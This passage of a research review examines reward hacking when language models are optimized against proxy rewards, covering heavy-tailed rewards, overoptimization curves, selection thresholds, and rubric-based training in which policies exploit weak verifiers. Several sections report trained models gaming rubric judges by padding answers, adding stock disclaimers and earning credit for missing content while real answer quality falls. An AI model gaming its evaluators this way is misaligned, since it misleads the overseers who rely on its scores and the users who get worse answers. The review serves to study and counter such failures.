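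| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed error, independent |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed error, with large errors concentrated on bad outputs |

If the target and error are independent and both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not analyse heavy-tailed targets with errors that depend on the target. In an earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where the target rises and then falls back to its unselected level, but Majka and El-Mhamdi classify these cases as weak because the target never drops to its minimum.

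When a proxy's error depends on the target, strong selection on the proxy can make outputs worse instead of merely failing to improve them. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong class, the target averages 1 before selection, and large errors are most likely where the target is near zero. If the chance of an error above x shrinks like 1/x², the average target among outputs that score above 100 is about 0.0001. If it shrinks like 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. At this threshold, the lighter tail lowers the average target more because an error of a given size is stronger evidence of a bad output. A story-writing loop would behave this way if the texts the judge overrated most also had the least story in them.

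Dependence can also cause a decline when every error is normal. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but noisy about middling ones. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Average quality is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, 0.57 above 2 and 0.32 above 4, because nearly all the highest scores belong to middling outputs that got lucky. (With extreme selection the average climbs again and approaches 1, not the 0 that the paper gives, but it never goes higher.)

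The usual checks on a score can miss this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet stronger selection lowers the target without limit. The errors differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst outputs. A designer who compared the judge's average error on good and bad stories would find no difference.

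### Why a KL penalty does not rescue a heavy-tailed reward

With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can go far wrong even when the usual KL penalty keeps it close to its start. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores of the starting policy's outputs have a heavy tail, then for any score and any KL budget, however small, some policy within that budget has a higher average score.

When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the starting policy by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Suppose that scores under the starting policy exceed x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves like the old one 99% of the time and produces outputs that score above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. Those outputs average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs above 100,000 once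 in 10,000 attempts also gains about 15 points, with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

If quality has a light tail, the average target value hardly changes, because almost every output is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend avoids this loophole because it grows as the outputs become more extreme, from about 100,000 for the first policy to about 10 million for the second.

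The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't establish that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty increases both the reward and the KL divergence, so the target could also rise. They expect more problems when the designer caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a set level. Under these limits, a policy that already gets large rewards from rare hacks increases its reward more by making those hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary outputs.

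A bounded score limits how much a rare output can raise the average. If a rubric returns a number between 0 and 1, an output that appears once in 10,000 attempts can add at most 0.0001 to the average. But compressing a heavy-tailed score into that range doesn't change which draft best-of-n sampling selects, because the drafts stay in the same order.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward with little divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed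 Rewards* (2026) described widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially.

This evidence is somewhat reassuring about heavy tails, but not about dependence. It also covers only familiar prompts and, in Kwa and colleagues' search, a small part of the possible text. Papers also differ in what they mean by a heavy tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) scales scores to between 0 and 1 and calls a prompt's tail heavy when many responses lie near the maximum, which is a different property.

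### The measured rise and fall

The best-known measurements of how the target changes as a proxy is optimized come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. They could not afford human labels at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

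They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. If target and error were independent and normal, the best policy for each KL budget would raise both the proxy and the target in a straight line in d, and the target would never fall. Gao and colleagues' gold scores bent downward. These curves fitted them well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

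The first curve is for best-of-n sampling and the second is for reinforcement learning, and each has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial slope, α, mainly to ordinary noise in the proxy, and the bend, β, mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

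For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 drafts. The whole gain disappears at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion drafts, more than most designers could generate. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that continued to about 2.7 times the best stopping point would lose everything it had gained.

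Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold score, while training on four times as much data improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

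A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score. It worked like early stopping, making the run settle at a shorter distance on the same gold-score curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the curve to estimate how much a loop would gain from retraining its reward model. If the designer splits a run of distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Going from four stages to eight therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues say that retraining on new human feedback slows the decline, but that the gains shrink each round. They also describe a similar decline at high KL for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

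These results seem to conflict with the evidence on tails. If reward models have light-tailed errors, and those errors are independent of quality, the gold score should not fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an output worse. They also mention that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have had heavy-tailed errors. The first explanation seems the most plausible for writing, because a judge that overrates ornate prose makes its largest errors on the most overwritten drafts.

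### Finding the peak

A designer who knows that true quality may start to fall as selection gets stronger still has to find the point where it does. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this question using ranks, which avoids any assumption about tails. Each of a model's outputs has a position u when sorted by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n sampling picks position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true quality of its picks depends only on n and on r(u), the average true quality at each position.

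Their main theorem states that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and the value of n at the peak the hacking threshold.

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose a draft is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The average value of the selected draft is 0.41 for one draft, 0.63 for the best of 4, 0.29 for the best of 25 and 0.95 for the best of 300, so it rises, falls and rises again. Someone who stopped at the first peak would miss the much higher values beyond it. The conclusion holds if true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the proxy rank increases. That condition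 is reasonable for a judge that is right about most drafts and wrong about the highest scorers, but a designer has to check it.

To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of outputs with both the proxy and a gold measure, convert the proxy scores to ranks, and solve

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Increasing n makes low positions rarer and high positions more common, and the integral is zero when the resulting gains and losses in true quality cancel. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation and similar ones for two other selection methods. One of these, soft best-of-n, chooses at random among the n drafts but favours those with higher scores. If n is already past the threshold, the designer can weaken that preference instead of generating fewer drafts.

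The first test of tuned selection used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest scores, where the relationship was reversed. When the reversal affected the top 5% of responses, tuned selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling, starting at about 50 drafts. A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, and tuning recovered the peak. When higher proxy scores meant lower true reward across the whole range, the best policy was not to select at all.

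*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. This is compatible with HedgeTune finding a threshold, because HedgeTune relies on gold scores already collected for outputs from the model and method in question, with enough samples from the tail to show the decline. A peak near the best of 1,000 depends mostly on the top 0.1% of outputs, and a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten of those. Reinforcement learning soon produces text that no sample from the starting model contains, so calibrating on the starting model cannot establish where the gold score will start to fall in such a run. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong case plausibly the default under heavy optimization. The tail measurements so far neither establish this nor rule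 it out.

### Experiments from 2026

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the best-of-n experiment with 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts. It records the peak gold score that each proxy reaches as selection gets stronger. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. On either curve, each additional comparison raises the peak by less. If the peak is proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

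Optimizing a proxy does not always improve the target, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features, including length, citations and legal phrasing. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The model's responses grew longer until they reached the length limit.

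The size of a proxy's errors may not be the right thing to measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by their effect on training and finds that some are harmless and some speed up the rise in true reward. It proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. Across three model families (Llama, OLMo and Qwen), these typically predicted a model's performance after training better than standard measures did. Error size is also an incomplete measure in the target-plus-error model, where two proxies with equal error variance can lead to opposite outcomes.

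It is less clear whether Gao and colleagues' curves hold for generative reward models, which give their judgments as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for several sizes of policy and reward model, but some of the exported KL values are negative, and the paper states that the plots are "not a fitted KL scaling law". Its conditions include a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 0.6 billion, both far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Extrapolating any of these curves to such systems would be guesswork.

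### When the gold measure is human taste

In the formula P = T + X, each output has one true value, but prose may have several. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained and general readers preferred opposite texts, so the same score would have a different error for each group. Selection could then be benign for one group and harmful for the other, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

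The experiments also made the gold standard unusually easy to learn. The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent, and the model was the same kind of network as the proxies. Khalaf and colleagues added wrong labels, but at random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset. Human readers' mistakes can be systematic. If most readers overrate confident prose when they read quickly, a reward model trained on their choices will overrate it too, and checking the model against more quick readings will not reveal the error. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and real intent as the main thing their experiments leave out.

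All the curves assume that the target stays fixed while the policy changes, but taste can shift with exposure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that adjusts its suggestions to a user's feedback, while the suggestions also change what the user asks for. The proxy underestimates this second effect. Across randomly chosen settings of the recommender, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. But of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the best available scored 56,539. Maier and colleagues note that such effects are stronger in systems with more influence on their surroundings. A writing model with many readers could cause them to tire of the devices that made its early stories popular.

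Readers also cannot measure the tails that the theorems depend on. They can say which of two stories is better or rate one out of ten, but neither answer shows whether an error was 5 or 500 on some underlying scale. It is easier to work with ranks. For each prompt, a designer can ask readers to compare the best of 100 drafts with the best of 1,000 and see whether they still prefer the one chosen by stricter selection. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 comparisons and more than 850,000 drafts, and the result would apply only to those readers, that model and that range of n.

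## Language-model judges and rubrics as measures of quality

When a language model grades text against a rubric, the score can go wrong in two places. The judge may misapply the criteria, for example by crediting a story with a satisfying ending because its last paragraph announces one. Or the criteria may omit something readers care about, so that even a judge who applies every criterion correctly gives a dull story full marks. Let P be the judge's score, T the target on the same scale, and R the score that a faultless judge would give under the same rubric. The proxy's error then splits into two parts:

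$$P - T = (P - R) + (R - T)$$

P − R is the error from misapplying the rubric, and R − T is the error from what the rubric omits. A better judge can shrink P − R but not R − T. A longer rubric may shrink R − T, but it also gives the judge more criteria to misapply.

### What happens to the qualities a score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why optimizing a proxy can reduce a quality that the proxy omits. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

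Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, while the target is the sum of all four attributes. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, no attribute can fall below zero, and the two attributes in each pair stay equal.

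| Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

As the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points, the target falls by almost 2 points, because the system gives up all remaining variety and well-being for slightly more revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimizer settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further.

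How much this lowers the target depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the table they stop at zero, and the target ends only slightly below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the target falls without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met.

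An incomplete proxy can still help for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in the target per unit of resource spent on it. They show that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the optimizer wastes no resources, small steps improve the target. In the table, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes until all four reach 5, where the target peaks. A designer who stopped or changed the proxy at that point would lose nothing. Similarly, a rubric's designer would list what the writing most lacks and revise the list as the writing changes. When the target is subjective, the designer has to go back to readers to find out what the writing lacks.

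Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to any AI system that responds to an evaluation. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has a limited amount of effort to divide. Training makes the system act as if dimension i had the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

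where w_i is the dimension's true worth, r_i is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation, and not the designer's real aim, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that omitted dimensions get no more effort than they would in the ideal allocation, and usually less, and that the target falls short of its ideal value.

A faithful run can still have that shortfall. For example, suppose two qualities have equal worth but the evaluation covers only one, λ is 0.5, r equals w, and the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The system puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality, and the target reaches 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split, which would be best. If the system had started with only 10% of its effort on the scored quality, the target would have started at 1.26, so optimizing the incomplete score would have raised the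 target. Wang and Huang call any shortfall from the ideal reward hacking, so their theorem doesn't show that optimization leaves a system worse than it was.

They also propose a distortion index, the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true worth, which a designer could estimate before deployment. Its ranking of dimensions is useful when they all respond to effort in the same way. But the paper also claims that a scored dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. This is false, because whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. If r is half of w in the example, the scored quality has an index of 0.75, yet it receives 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%.

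Both models assume that an optimizer can trade one quality for another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the effect weakens when the same effort improves several qualities, as it might if learning to plan a plot also improved a story's pacing. They are less convincing about judges that give one overall score. They treat such a score as covering a single dimension because it is a single number, but in their own model the system maximizes a single weighted sum, and a score that responded to every quality in proportion to its worth would cause no distortion. Experiments would have to show whether a judge's overall impression comes close to that, and their paper contains none.

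### Measuring a judge's mistakes during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI, measures misapplication and omission separately. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with its own rubric, and a verifier marked each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). The reward for a response was

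$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns its points by avoiding the fault. If a response meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and avoids a fault worth −2, it scores 0.7. The training rubrics used only positive weights.

In each field, the researchers trained one model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They graded the same responses with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never influenced training. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

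$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{all newly credited weight}}$$

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Wrongly credited, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
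|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The panel judged that, by the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of what the model was newly earning credit for was missing from its responses. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine.

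The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. The model writes new responses at each check, so some credits appear by chance even when it has learned nothing. Mistaken credits are especially likely to come and go. The rate also rises when real improvement slows, because fewer of the new credits are correct.

The weak verifier's mistakes eventually lowered the panel's score. In medicine, it rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own score kept rising. The panel still scored the finished model much higher on the rubric than the original. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a loss of a quarter,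 which doesn't match its own scores.) With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of rejected credit and used GPT-5.4 to describe why the verifier erred. In 36% of them, the verifier accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) found the same sort of error in medical tasks and called it "vacuous credit", meaning a high mark for a criterion whose required content is missing from the response.

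Loosely written criteria make such mistakes easier. *RUBAS* (2026), which used rubrics to train agents to behave safely, compared model-written rubrics with a version that people had revised. The revised version was generally stricter, which suggests the revisers mostly tightened criteria that had been too permissive or vague.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is weak reassurance

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on a fixed set of responses. *Health-SCORE* (2026) summarizes the largest such check in medicine, in which HealthBench's developers tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 60,896 examples. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) compared the small grader used in its training with a doctor's labels and found an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.85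 for GPT-4.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this kind of test on both of their verifiers, and the difference looks modest. Against medical experts' labels, the weak verifier scored 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2. In science the scores were 74.5 and 80.1. The gap was much larger under training, where the weak verifier's exploitation rate climbed to 65% in medicine while the strong one's stayed near 20%. A designer who saw only the accuracy scores might reasonably have chosen the cheaper verifier. Accuracy on ordinary answers can hide this gap because it averages over all of a judge's mistakes, including many that the model would never learn to exploit in training.

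The panel's members scored about the same as the strong verifier on the same test, so when the panel rejected a credit the verifier had given, equally good graders may have disagreed. An error by the verifier is more likely, though, because all three members had to reject the credit. The experts had also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to a different set of questions, and nobody checked the panel against experts on the heavily optimized answers, where it mattered most.

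### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three large models over every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when a run had stopped improving. They show the model being trained the rubric for a question and have it write ten responses. They then measure how probable the model finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

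$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). The gap is normally negative because a model usually assigns text a higher probability in the setting that produced it. A gap of −0.2 means that tokens are on average (geometric mean) about 1.2 times as probable with the rubric in view. As the gap closes, the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. The size of the gap is an estimate of the KL divergence per token between the model's output distributions with and without the rubric.

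Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly whether or not they are connected, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end. Across three model sizes in medicine, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel score. Stopping at the verifier's highest score would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the gap was the better stopping rule by a small margin.

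The measurements also suggest that training taught the model to anticipate a rubric's criteria. Given the rubric, the untrained model already scored 0.75 in medicine by the panel's count, about twice the trained model's highest score without it in the weak-verifier run. The model could largely meet the criteria once it knew them. If training mainly taught the model to anticipate them, what it learned can be no better than the rubric, and the self-internalization gap cannot detect what the rubric omits. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept closing while the model's answers became worse by another standard.

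### Better scores, worse answers

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the trained and untrained models twice, once with the rubric and once without it. In the strong-verifier medical run, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Of the 432 prompts on which neither comparison was a tie, 304 showed exactly this reversal. Without the rubric, the judges gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

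| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This looks like the drain that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Criteria requiring the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, while those requiring the absence of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. Over the run, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easy to list what an answer should contain but hard to list the ways it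 could be misleading or tedious.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, called for "special attention to factual correctness", and required them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. The correctness score depended on the number of wrong claims, with one or two earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3, so a longer answer loses marks even if the same fraction of its claims is wrong. This may explain much of the result, because for a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. A patient might reasonably prefer either the shorter answer or the fuller one, and the comparison cannot determine which.

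A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. The corresponding drops in science were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

When the researchers repeated the medical comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They link the smaller drop to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That balance cannot explain the ratings made without a rubric, because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the original questions.

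Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they cannot tell how much results would vary between runs. They also describe their explanation of the cause as correlational, because they did not retrain with a different balance of rubrics. Rubric rewards do not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on expert-written criteria for following instructions, and the model's score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter.

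### Is the fault in the criteria or in the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, with three training runs per condition. It argues that the problem comes from adding up separate criteria. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up points with easy advice. If four criteria have equal weight, an answer that tells a patient to rest, drink water and see a doctor, but doesn't mention calling an ambulance, scores 0.75.

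Before training the model, they tested for this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues are consistent with this incentive, since the criteria that improved most in their medical run were safety disclaimers, which a model can satisfy with a stock sentence.

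The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical questions and scored it in two ways. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
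|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria rewritten as a few all-or-nothing requirements | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Summing the criteria is therefore part of the cause, and length by itself explains little. But most of the loss remained under every alternative. The researchers attribute the rest to the addition that remains between groups, but in one of their controls, which merged all the criteria into a single requirement and left nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9.

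The missing penalties could explain some of the remaining collapse, because the physicians' criteria penalize burying an urgent referral in a long answer and the training criteria did not. But when the researchers added clauses naming such failures, appropriateness rose only from 34.5 to 36.8, a difference comparable to the variation between runs. Neither the missing penalties nor the sum explains the whole collapse.

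The results also varied greatly by subject. The researchers showed two judges pairs of answers without any rubric, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained on the sum:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

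In science, the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts on the same answers. Someone using only one of them would have been confident, and possibly wrong, about whether training had helped. Even without a rubric, the choice of judge remains a source of error. Agreement between judges is only modest evidence that they are right, since they may share the same preferences.

Writing, the subject closest to the story loop, had the best results. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its appropriateness score rose by 16 points. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that a model trained on writing may work extra material into the text, while a medical model adds it at the end. Extra detail may also do less harm in an essay than in advice to a worried parent. The medical results therefore shouldn't be applied to fiction without a separate test using human readers.

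### Checks against human experts

Many studies that consult experts ask them to judge the rubric rather than the answers it produces. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts who did not know the source of each criterion rated the study's criteria as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. For *HuatuoGPT-3*, a senior medical student examined 130 rubrics and found fault with four. Such checks can catch a bad criterion, but an expert reviewing a rubric item by item may not notice what is missing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that a fixed rubric can also become obsolete as training changes the model's behaviour, so some gaps may appear only later.

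Expert editing of rubrics seems to improve the resulting model. *ClinAlign* (2026) trained models on draft rubrics and on versions that physicians had corrected, and the corrected versions gave better results on benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly rely on model judges too, so patients or doctors may not notice the gain.

A more direct check is whether people prefer the output with the higher rubric score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested this on long research reports. Even after the rubric generator was trained on human preferences, its rubrics identified the preferred report only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A proxy with that accuracy can still guide mild selection, but stronger optimization could exploit its many errors.

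The best evidence that rubric training can satisfy experts comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using goals and rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained model and the starting model. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals, and they approved 84% of the rubric items.

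Two features of the training may have helped. A plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as overlooked flaws, vagueness and unnecessary cost. A plan could therefore lose credit on any item for many faults that a list of required contents would miss. Goel and colleagues had also seen plans grow much longer in early experiments, so they let the model reason at any length but penalized final plans above a strict limit. The experts judged only the written plans, and nobody carried them out to see whether the research succeeded.

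This result doesn't contradict the medical ones, because the tasks, rubrics and length limits all differed. The evidence also differs. Rajendhran and colleagues' two annotators preferred the trained story writer, and Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained planner. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask doctors to compare the medical answers, so the evidence that those answers became worse comes from other language models.

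## Human approval as the measure

People's considered judgment is the final standard for a subjective target. Human raters can replace a language-model judge to address its errors, but a loop can collect only their approval, which is the verdict they give in the time available and with what they know. Approval can differ from considered judgment because raters miss errors, an output flatters or persuades them, or their standards shift as they get used to what the system produces.

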